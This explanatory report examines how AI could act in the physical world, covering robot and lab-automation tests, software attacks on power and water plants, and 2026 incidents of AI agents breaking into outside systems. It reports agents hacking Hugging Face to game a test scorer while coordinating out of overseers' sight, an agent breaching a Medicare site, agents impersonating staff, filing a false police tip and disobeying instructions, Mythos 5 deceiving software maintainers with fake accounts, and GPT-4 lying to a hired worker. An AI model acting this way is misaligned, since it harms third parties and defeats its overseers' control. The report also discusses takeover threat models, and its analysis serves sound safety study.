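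In the newest of these tests, language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, set ten household and industrial tasks. Each model wrote code to direct the robot while a separate program kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November. It completed 61 of its 100 attempts and scored 71.0 out of 100, including partial credit. GPT-6 Astra, which had begun reaching customers in September, scored 46.1.

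All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None of them got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. Whenever a model moved a box to a shelf, it squeezed the box between the robot's palms without using the fingers. The winning model could play a toy piano but failed to load the laundry, which fits Moravec's paradox that some tasks people find easy are hard for machines, and vice versa.

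### Whether bodies or controlling models are the bottleneck

If a person can complete a task by controlling a robot, the robot's body is good enough for that task. People steered the Butter-Bench robot to a 95 per cent success rate, so its failures under AI control came from the planning models. A researcher with more robotics experience than the volunteers wrote a program that made the robot dog fetch its ball, so the dog was capable of the task. The BEHAVIOR organisers supplied 10,000 recordings of people doing the household tasks by remote control. For work of this kind, Yudkowsky and Soares seem right to suspect that software limits robots more than hardware does.

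Sometimes the software connecting an AI model to a robot limits how well the model performs. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which a group called Robocurve had OpenAI's Astra use real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, and the median time was 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then kept the same model and arms but let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts, the median time fell to 4 minutes, and the average AI processing cost fell from $164 to $13.

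Remote control is less informative about hands. An operator can't feel around the back of a pipe with a gripper that sends her only pictures, so she never records that task and no model learns it from her. Brooks's argument is strongest for tasks like this, where the robot's lack of touch also causes the lack of training data. The simulated humanoid's trouble with laundry could come from its three-fingered hands, the models, or both. Testing a person with the same controls would help show which.

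How well robots work also depends on their surroundings. Anthropic's researchers rated how well current robots could do the physical tasks in American jobs. According to El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026), they judged that robots could do 49.8 per cent of the tasks only in places built for the machine, such as an assembly line, and that 26.3 per cent were out of reach because robots lacked fine motor skill or balance. That leaves about 24 per cent that robots could do in less controlled places. A business that can rebuild a workspace around a robot doesn't have to wait for robots with better hands. The percentages are judgments, not trial results, but they fit the pattern in the measured success rates.

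A language model can therefore become much more capable in the physical world without itself changing. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call the improvement that comes from connecting a model to sensors and actuators "embodiment gain". A developer might test a model, find that it cannot move a robot arm reliably, and release it. If someone else later connects it to a good VLA, the developer's test no longer shows what the model can do. Anyone estimating what an AI could do with a fleet of robots should test it with the control software the fleet already has.

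### Novices at the laboratory bench

In Yudkowsky's laboratory story, the AI needs a person to mix what the suppliers send. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested how much practical laboratory work 153 novices could do with an AI's advice. One group could ask AI models from mid-2025 for help, and the other relied on the internet.

In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent of people completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the other group. If the groups were almost equal in size, these percentages represent four people and five people. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help made success on a typical single task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI having reduced success by about a quarter or having more than doubled it.

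The trial is good evidence that a chatbot in 2025 did not turn beginners into competent technicians. The chatbot may still have helped, because so few people finished in either group that even a doubling would have been easy to miss. Tacit knowledge probably explains part of the difficulty. A model can describe a technique correctly, and the person carrying it out can still make a small mistake that goes unnoticed.

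Claude gave Anthropic's staff much more obvious help with the robot dog, because it could write the code itself and the result appeared on a screen. In the laboratory, beginners had to carry out the advice by hand. Models have advanced a great deal since mid-2025, but no comparable trial with models from 2026 seems to have appeared. Newer models should help more if beginners mainly lack knowledge, but the improvement could be small if beginners mainly lack practice.

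### Laboratories that AI directs

In an automated laboratory, an AI can direct machines instead of relying on a novice to do the physical work. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described an experiment in which GPT-5 directed Ginkgo's machines. The experiment aimed to make a harmless test protein more cheaply, using a mixture of biological ingredients instead of living cells.

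GPT-5 chose which mixtures to try. Software checked that the equipment could carry out each design, then the machines measured out the liquids, moved the plates that held them, and recorded how much protein each mixture produced. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next round. It tested more than 36,000 mixtures in this way, and the cost per gram fell to about 40 per cent below the previous best. Ginkgo's staff prepared the supplies, loaded and unloaded the machines, and supervised the process.

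This task suited an AI very well. Each mixture produced a number, a bad mixture wasted little, and the machines could test thousands of them. The machines didn't need skilful hands because, like warehouse robots, they worked in a space designed for them, moving standard plates between fixed stations. People had already chosen the goal, built the laboratory and worked out the basic procedure. A new procedure, for which nobody knows what to measure or why an attempt failed, would be a much harder test.

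The experiment still shows that an AI can run a large programme of physical experiments with no robot of its own and no novice following its advice. This makes it more believable that an AI could get laboratory work done from a distance, as in Yudkowsky's story. It gives little support to the claim that a design would work almost the first time, since GPT-5 made its progress through thousands of trials. An AI using such a laboratory against its owners would also need them to keep the machines running and supplied for that many trials without asking what the experiments were for.

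## Attacks and faults in software that had physical effects

Ginkgo chose to let GPT-5 use its machines. Most of the machinery that people depend on belongs to companies that would never knowingly give a stranger such access, but attackers have broken into some of it. These break-ins and a few accidents are the best evidence of how much physical damage software can do through existing equipment.

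### How a command becomes movement

An industrial control system is the set of computers that runs a physical plant such as a power grid, a waterworks or a factory. A sensor measures, for example, the water level in a tank. A controller compares the reading with the level the operators want and signals an actuator if the two differ. The controller is usually a programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer that can run for years in a hot or dusty place.

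Suppose a water tower should hold four metres of water and the sensor reads three. The controller starts the pump's motor and stops it when the water reaches four metres. A circuit breaker is a heavy switch. In many breakers, a small electrical signal releases a spring that pulls the metal contacts apart and stops the current. An enrichment centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate lighter atoms from heavier ones, and its controller sets the speed by adjusting the motor's electricity supply.

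Operators watch many of these machines at once from a control room, which may be miles away, and can open a breaker or change a water level from their screens. An intruder who takes over an operator's screen can do the same. Many plants have separate safety equipment that shuts the process down if, say, the pressure gets too high. Some of this equipment runs on software, but some works without it, such as a relief valve that the pressure pushes open.

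### Attacks on machinery

In March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States ran the Aurora test to find out whether commands alone could wreck a generator. Their program operated the switches between a 27-ton diesel generator and the grid so that they violently strained the engine, which shook, smoked and broke. The engineers had set up both the generator and the connection, so nobody lost power and they didn't have to break in. The test showed that software can destroy a large machine, but not how hard it would be to get the same access to a working power station.

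Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by making them run at harmful speeds, and it fed false readings to the plant's technicians. TechTarget's *News brief* dates its use to as early as 2009, a year before researchers discovered it. Outside analysts estimate that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges, which it did over the following months while it continued to enrich uranium. The attack had no direct effect on the public. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It took years of preparation and detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment. Natanz was cut off from the internet, so somebody had to carry the program inside, knowingly or not.

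The first blackout that hackers are known to have caused was in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. The attackers had spent more than six months inside the networks of three regional electricity companies. They opened breakers at about 30 substations and cut off around 225,000 customers for one to six hours. Crews restored the power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The attackers had also damaged the equipment that let the control rooms operate the breakers remotely, so staff were still operating some of them by hand two months later.

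A year later, another attack cut off about a fifth of the electricity Kyiv was using at that time of night, for just over an hour. The software was more automated than in 2015, but the outage was shorter. The security company Dragos later concluded that the attackers had wanted to damage equipment when the operators restored power. That part of the attack failed, but the damage could have taken weeks or months to repair.

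In 2017 attackers used a program known as Triton to reach the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down twice, apparently because the attackers made a mistake and the safety system responded correctly to a fault. Nobody was hurt and no machinery is known to have been damaged. The main consequences were lost production and a long investigation. According to later press reports, the attackers had been in the company's network since 2014. The US government has linked them to a Russian state research institute. Triton is the most worrying of these cases because an attacker who quietly disabled the safety system and then caused a dangerous fault might kill people.

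### Failures of office software

A company can also lose the use of its machinery when nobody has touched the control system. The table gives four examples.

| Event | What stopped | How long it lasted | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Container ports, drug production, parcel deliveries | About ten days for the shipping company Maersk to rebuild its computers | $10 billion worldwide |
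| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | A pipeline carrying about 45% of the fuel used on the American east coast | Five days | Ransom of about $4.4 million, part of which the authorities recovered |
| CrowdStrike fault, 2024 | Flights, medical appointments, payments | About a week for most computers | $5.4 billion in direct losses for the largest American companies |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Car production | About five weeks | £1.9 billion for the British economy |

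The figure for NotPetya comes from the White House, the one for CrowdStrike from the insurer Parametrix, and the one for Jaguar Land Rover from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades such events. All three are rough estimates.

NotPetya wiped data from office computers. It first spread through Ukrainian accounting software, and Western governments blame Russian military intelligence. Maersk's cranes still worked, but staff at its ports could no longer look up which container was where, so lorries queued at the gates. The company reinstalled 45,000 personal computers and 4,000 servers. A power cut had disconnected its office in Ghana before the attack, and the computers there held the only surviving copy of some essential data. Maersk's chairman said that staff working by hand had kept the fall in shipping volumes to about 20 per cent.

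Criminals seeking money broke into Colonial Pipeline's business computers. The company itself shut down the pipeline because it feared the attack would spread to the controls. Drivers rushed to buy petrol, and more than 10,000 filling stations ran out. An attacker can therefore stop a physical service just by making its owners doubt that it is safe to run.

CrowdStrike, which sells security software, mistakenly sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1 per cent of the world's total. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers couldn't download a correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. No attack on an industrial control system has disrupted so many places at once. An AI authorized to send updates for widely used software would have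 a similar reach without breaking into each customer's network.

### Attacks on power and water in 2025 and 2026

Attacks with physical effects are still rare. The security company Waterfall counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. Waterfall sells protection against such attacks, and some victims never report them, so the true number could differ.

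In late December 2025, attackers disrupted about 30 sites in Poland that generate power and heat, including wind and solar farms. Dragos attributed the attack with medium confidence to a Russian state group, according to The Hacker News' *Russian ELECTRUM Tied to December 2025 Cyber Attack on Polish Power Grid* (2026). The attack damaged some equipment beyond repair, but nobody lost power. Dragos could not tell whether the attackers had tried to operate the machinery or only to cut its communications, and it thought they had acted in a hurry.

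A British power plant went offline for four days in July 2026. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed a cyber incident at a "small-scale energy generator", according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Telegraph that Iranian hackers were responsible. The attack had no noticeable effect on the national electricity supply.

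That same month, attackers locked the operators of many American waterworks out of their controllers. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists loss of pressure and flooding among the effects. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. CISA, the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, counted more than 100 targeted systems in at least 12 states, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. Some of these attacks caused no disruption.

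Minnesota had more than 30 of the targeted water systems. In the town of Braham, the well and treatment plant stopped until operators restored them. Most of the other utilities switched to manual control and kept the water flowing, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. Some places told people to boil their water, but the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* reports that officials had no evidence of unsafe drinking water. The American government has tentatively blamed Iran.

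A much larger case is in dispute. Caracas lost power on 3 January 2026 while American forces were seizing the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. *Hacking the Grid* (Zonouz, 2026) attributes the blackout to a precise manipulation of the grid's control systems and rules out bombed or severed power lines. If this is right, a state has used software to black out parts of a capital city as part of a military operation. The case is weaker evidence than the Ukrainian ones, which investigators examined in detail, because outsiders have difficulty establishing the cause of a blackout during a military raid.

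Large outages also happen without any attack. In November 2026, Microsoft's services and the US aviation regulator's systems both had widespread disruptions. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the disruptions were unrelated and that no cyberattack had caused them, according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026).

### How far attackers used AI

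The strongest official evidence is *Defending an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, August 2026), which warned that attackers were using AI to write programs for breaking into industrial controllers. The five American agencies judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and preparing for later disruption, but reported no damage from these programs.

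There is no public confirmation that AI helped to cause the flooding and pressure loss in July. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) connects the AI-written programs with the attacks on waterworks. The same people may be behind both campaigns, but the FBI had observed the July attacks only on another manufacturer's controllers, and its alert does not mention AI.

Attackers relied on AI much more heavily in a break-in at a Mexican water utility between December 2025 and February 2026. Dragos examined 350 items they left behind, most of them malicious programs written by AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports that the company concluded Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the stolen data. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers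 used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, Claude identified on its own a system connected to the water equipment as a potentially critical target. The attackers, who seemed to have no experience with such equipment, tried to reach it and failed.

OpenAI confirmed part of this account, saying that attackers in the wider campaign had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from the systems they broke into, and that it had banned their accounts. The description of Claude's role relies on Dragos, which sells security for industrial equipment and has a commercial reason to emphasise the threat. But Dragos also found that the AI had invented no new methods of attacking industrial systems, which makes the threat seem less serious.

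AI has helped people prepare attacks on physical equipment, and in Mexico it probably did much of the preparation. There is no confirmed case of AI causing physical damage to a power or water system.

### Why the damage stayed limited

The attacks on machinery show that software can break equipment and interrupt essential services without a robot. But the confirmed damage has been local or temporary. The longest blackout in Ukraine lasted about six hours, and the British plant was running again in four days. Markwayne Mullin, the US secretary of homeland security, said past Iranian attacks were "localized" and caused minimal damage, but warned that future ones could be devastating.

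People can limit the effects of a software attack by running equipment by hand. No program, however clever, can stop a worker from turning a handwheel. Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* explains that, according to the FBI and EPA, the effects of the July attacks depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation, and that American rules require gas pipeline operators to rehearse manual operation.

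But this protection depends on having enough people. The treatment plant in Concord, New Hampshire, has less than half the staff it would need to run offline, according to New Hampshire Bulletin's *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH's water suppliers* (2026). It could perhaps borrow workers from a neighbouring town for a week, unless that town were under attack too. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* reports that the July attacks already forced utilities into sustained manual operation. More capable AI would weaken this protection mostly by replacing the staff. If a company lets AI run its plant and dismisses the people who used to, it will eventually have nobody who knows how to run the plant by hand.

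Safety equipment can prevent an intruder's commands from causing an explosion or a fire. The attackers who used Triton reached the software in such equipment, but they seem to have failed because of a mistake that better programmers might have avoided. AI could help attackers avoid such mistakes. It could also help them understand how a plant works, since drawings and manuals are often public. Gartner analyst Katell Thielemann worries in TechTarget that anyone determined enough can now learn this. Mechanical protection is harder to defeat, because a relief valve with no computer in it can't receive commands. An AI would need a person or a robot at the plant to interfere with it.

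The variety of industrial systems has probably slowed attackers more than anything else. Two waterworks may have different pumps, controllers and wiring, so a program that stops one may do nothing to the other. Attackers used to need the equipment itself or had to study its manuals at length. Experts told Sabin that AI is reducing the time and expertise this takes, while the basic methods of breaking in have hardly changed.

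Suppose a team of ten people needs six months to prepare an attack on one electricity company, about as long as the attackers spent inside the Ukrainian companies. Preparing attacks on 100 companies in the same time would take 1,000 skilled people, a serious commitment even for a large country. Karnofsky's scenario has hundreds of millions of AI copies, so 1,000 would be a tiny share of them.

But each additional break-in increases the chance of getting caught. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being discovered during those six months, the chance that all 100 would stay hidden would be about 0.6 per cent (0.95 to the power 100). Discovering one break-in might not reveal the others, though, and some intruders stay hidden for far longer. Hammer cites an official finding that Chinese state hackers had been inside American infrastructure networks for at least five years.

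Attackers may not need to study every plant separately if many plants use the same equipment. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims in July had similar networks, set up by outside contractors, which may have let the attackers repeat their success. The CrowdStrike fault spread widely because millions of computers ran the same software. Greater standardisation would therefore make it easier to attack many places even if AI stopped improving.

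Human repair crews are the remaining protection. If an attack damages *N* sites, each repair occupies one crew for *d* days, and *C* crews are available, the repairs take roughly

*T = N · d / C*

If an attack damaged 30 sites, as in Poland, and each repair took one crew two days, ten crews would finish in six days. The same crews would need 600 days to repair 3,000 sites. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why repair times after local attacks are a poor guide to repair times after a national attack. Crews from other regions can help after a local attack, but a national attack would leave every region short of crews at the same time.

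The difficulty of each repair also matters. Millions of computers recovered from the CrowdStrike fault in about a week because almost every office has somebody who can restart a computer. Zonouz says that repairing large transformers or generators after an attack could take months. An AI could increase *N* by attacking many places at once, but it would still have to cause lasting damage at each of them, and the attackers in Kyiv failed to do that at a single place. AI could also help the defenders find faults faster and decide which repairs to do first.

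These four protections don't fully explain the record, because many attackers didn't want to do as much damage as they could. The Forrester analyst Paddy Harrington told TechTarget that criminal groups want money and that hurting people is bad for business, while states have to worry about retaliation. A hostile AI might have neither concern. But by Heninger's argument, an AI that still needed the grid would have a reason to leave it working. It would be more likely to attack selectively, or to threaten an attack, than to cause a permanent national blackout.

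An AI would also struggle to rule people by taking control of their power and water systems. None of the attackers in these cases ran a plant for long against its owners' wishes. The owners could disconnect the equipment and operate it by hand, or shut it down, and they could eventually replace the controllers.

Defenders can make many of these attacks harder without better technology. EPA says that waterworks can often improve their cybersecurity by changing procedures, which even utilities with little money can do. Sabin reports that the agency tried to require basic measures under President Biden but withdrew the requirement after legal challenges from states and industry groups.

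## Incidents in which AI agents reached outside systems or used people

People chose the targets in the attacks on power and water, but in 2026 AI agents also broke into organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Most of the well-documented cases happened while AI companies or government researchers were training or testing the agents, often with some safeguards switched off, so these cases are better evidence of what agents can do than of how the products on sale usually behave.

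### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which they were authorised to attack only a practice target.

Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, and submit it as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't lead to the flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. The three investigators, including Cotra, spent six days at OpenAI.

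OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. On 8 July a stuck agent began leaving messages for the others in a software library they all used. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on this message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest, as far as METR could tell, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

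METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal answers. Within hours they had worked out the flags without using the intended weaknesses. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and reject flags obtained this way, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI was running no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

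METR based this on the reasoning that the models write out before they act. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' past attempts, which means many had both motives. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they left most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, and did not have time to check these counts in detail. The main finding fits the messages that METR quotes, but the numbers are rough.

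According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. They went from access to one server to administrator control of several parts of Hugging Face's computing system in less than 13 hours. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems. By 19 July, agents had administrator control of a group of computers in its research environment, though OpenAI says its products and customers' data were unaffected.

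Hugging Face noticed the attack first and cut the agents off on 13 July. Three days later, it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. At that point it had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A large share of the agents had stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, so Hugging Face's defences may be only part of the reason the attack ended.

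OpenAI's staff followed up an alert on 19 July, realised the next day that the attackers were probably their own agents, and stopped the test. They removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. On 29 July they found and shut down another version of the research model that was still running.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances. Its agents had been leaving one another messages since May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the same behaviour in ExploitGym, but the people on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI closed the weakness it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. New messages appeared the next day. OpenAI did not try to switch the agents off until 12 days after that, but it was still able to.

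Karnofsky's argument assumes that large numbers of AI copies would coordinate. These agents did so for days without being asked. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few limited what they did for ethical reasons, but this rarely made much difference. METR searched for agents that had considered alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which had done so.

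The coordination was also patchy. One agent accidentally impersonated another, and one gave the rest about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, which OpenAI had trained to work with other agents, so systems from rival companies might not cooperate as readily. METR did not find agents pursuing power for its own sake. They collected passwords and administrator rights because these might help them pass a test, a less sinister motive, though the problem for Hugging Face was the same.

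### Break-ins that the owners missed

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when a statistics website blocked its access to some information. The site belonged to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent broke in, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, read parts of the site's internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Australia's government learned about the break-in nearly three months after it happened, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

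Nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, had noticed the break-in. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September, and agency staff found the email the next day, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the break-in might never have come to light without that email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents.

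Some of the other incidents became public slowly. OpenAI confirmed only after a Reuters report that a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki (Fortune, 2026). In October it disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but had not discovered them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

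After OpenAI's first announcement, Anthropic looked for similar cases in 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into real organisations. These runs involved three models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding with a contractor.

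| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took passwords and similar credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, then used credentials from a security company | Decided that it must still be in a simulation |
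| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic finds the newest model's decision to stop somewhat encouraging, but acknowledges that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The models used basic methods, and the two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the incidents. However, an automatic defence at the public registry did remove Mythos 5's package about an hour after the model published it.

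In May 2026, a Google Gemini model got onto the internet from a badly configured test and broke into the systems of three companies, according to Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*.

In October a research company called Trajectory Labs deliberately gave agents an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to nonexistent mathematical problems, supposedly from an Epoch AI test, and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began searching Epoch AI's real website for administrators' passwords and private records. Some agents in the experiment posed as staff. Epoch AI noticed and set up a hotline where the agents could write to its employees. In three hours the agents sent 487 messages and made more than 200 attempts to reach the test's private records.

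The researchers then moved the experiment to a copy of the website, but some agents realised it was a copy and found the real one again. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), on the Russian-language site AndreyEx, relays Trajectory Labs' statement that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch AI could not confirm this. The agents' instructions make the experiment weak evidence of how agents behave without such instructions. But people who want results do tell their software to keep trying, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack did not need to be told.

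The public record probably leaves out a lot. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against such incidents, has counted 59 public cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, and that only 12 per cent of the disclosures gave the exact model and version. Such a list can't include undiscovered incidents, and in several of the cases above the victim didn't know about the incident.

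### Physical equipment

The agents in these cases reached servers, databases, websites and source code, and none of the accounts describes an agent operating machinery. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in November that loss-of-control events were so far "occurring in cyberspace", but could easily occur in financial markets. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes him and describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, in which an agent wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing email to someone not authorised to see it, but never ran them.

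These agents' skills would also be useful against a power company or a waterworks. The attackers in Ukraine needed administrator-level access and stolen credentials too, before they could open any breakers. But they also had to understand the equipment, and the attackers at the Mexican water utility failed even with Claude's help. An agent that stumbled into an industrial network while looking for the answer to a test question might do damage by accident, but it would need to know a lot more to operate the plant for its own purposes.

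AI agents are likely to get permission to use more machines. Anthropic has begun a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a specification meant to let AI agents operate physical devices safely. Its first users are scientific laboratories and advanced manufacturers. GPT-5 already had permission to run Ginkgo's laboratory machines. An agent that oversteps its instructions in a place like that would not need to break into a system to get access to equipment.

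### Agents that asked people for help

An AI agent that controls no machines can still ask a person for help. The best-known example is from 2023, when the group that later became METR tested GPT-4 before its release. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher operated the browser for the model, so GPT-4 did not do everything by itself. The test showed that a model could invent a plausible lie to get help, and that one person believed it.

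In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while Andon Labs' employees did the physical work, such as filling the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude had not recruited these workers. Their employer had helped set up the experiment, so they had good reason to cooperate.

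A more ambitious version of the idea is a marketplace where agents hire strangers for errands in the physical world. The blog Daily Planet quotes an essay from the magazine *Noema* which argues that agents already depend on people for physical subtasks and will increasingly dictate the terms. The passage doesn't say how many jobs agents have ordered and paid for and people have finished, which would be more useful than the number of people registered, because thousands can register on a website without getting any work. It would also matter who sent the agent. If a person tells an agent to have a parcel collected, the person is still the customer, and the agent is a convenient way of placing the order.

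Agents also need money to hire people. Before Mythos 5 published its malicious package, it tried to get an email address and looked for a phone number to sign up with. It tried several ways of getting money for the number, all without success, then found a free email provider. An agent that cannot pay for a phone number cannot pay a courier either. This was one run, though, and an agent whose owner had given it a bank account would not have had this problem.

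On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). The agents had also submitted a federal form after being told not to. Emergency services and public offices have to take messages from strangers seriously, so an agent could get their staff to act without paying them or earning their trust.

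During the attack on Hugging Face, agents decided against using a person. One agent found that it could send email and considered asking a researcher for access to private data. It consulted the other agents first, and one objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access. The first agent then dropped the idea. The agent that objected had probably joined in the hacking, so its training seems to have made it object more to manipulating a person than to breaking into a computer. That is reassuring but not reliable, because another model hesitated only briefly two weeks later.

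### The attempt to deceive a software maintainer

That model was Mythos 5, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing. AISI had given agents a hacking challenge with open internet access and the developers' filters against dangerous hacking switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

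In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project that it apparently thought was connected to its task. Maintainers, the volunteers or employees who look after such a project, have to approve any change. Mythos 5 researched the maintainers, proposed the change from one invented account, and used a second to pose as someone who had independently reviewed the code. It also emailed the maintainers under false names.

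According to Willison (2026), who quotes AISI's technical paper, a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, and Mythos 5 denied it. It then planned a supporting comment from its other account and decided to wait a few minutes so that the two accounts would look unconnected. The campaign took about a day and a half. The maintainer refused the change.

Another person was suspicious and ran the code in an isolated environment, which Mythos 5 could briefly access. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and they ended every run within an hour of the alert. They had not been watching the agents' actions in real time, and they found the attempted deception only when they investigated the alert.

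AISI found no resulting harm, but it thinks that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being careful. It is also unsure how far Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had made the challenge look impossible to solve legitimately. That doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents did the same in some runs where they had everything they needed.

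The rate of bad behaviour was far higher in AISI's test than in Anthropic's review. AISI found it in ten of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, giving that model a rate of about 21 per cent. Anthropic found it in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The two counted somewhat different things, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Neither figure is a good estimate for an agent doing an everyday task such as booking a holiday. Together they suggest that the rate depends heavily on the task and the agent's access, and that a developer's tests under one set of conditions may be very misleading about another.

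### How much these cases show about human helpers

People discussing takeover often fail to distinguish between three claims about humans who help an AI. The weakest is that an agent can pay or persuade someone to do one task, and the cases support it well. The TaskRabbit worker solved the puzzle, Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves, and in the persuasion experiments people gave more to charity after talking to an AI. This is unsurprising, since people do small jobs every day for customers they never meet.

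It is harder to get people to act against their own interests, and these cases show more clearly that AIs will try than that they can succeed. Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainers without being told to, and failed. GPT-4's lie worked, but the worker gave up very little by solving one puzzle. Human fraudsters succeed often enough to make a living, so there is no good reason to think that an AI with similar skills would never succeed.

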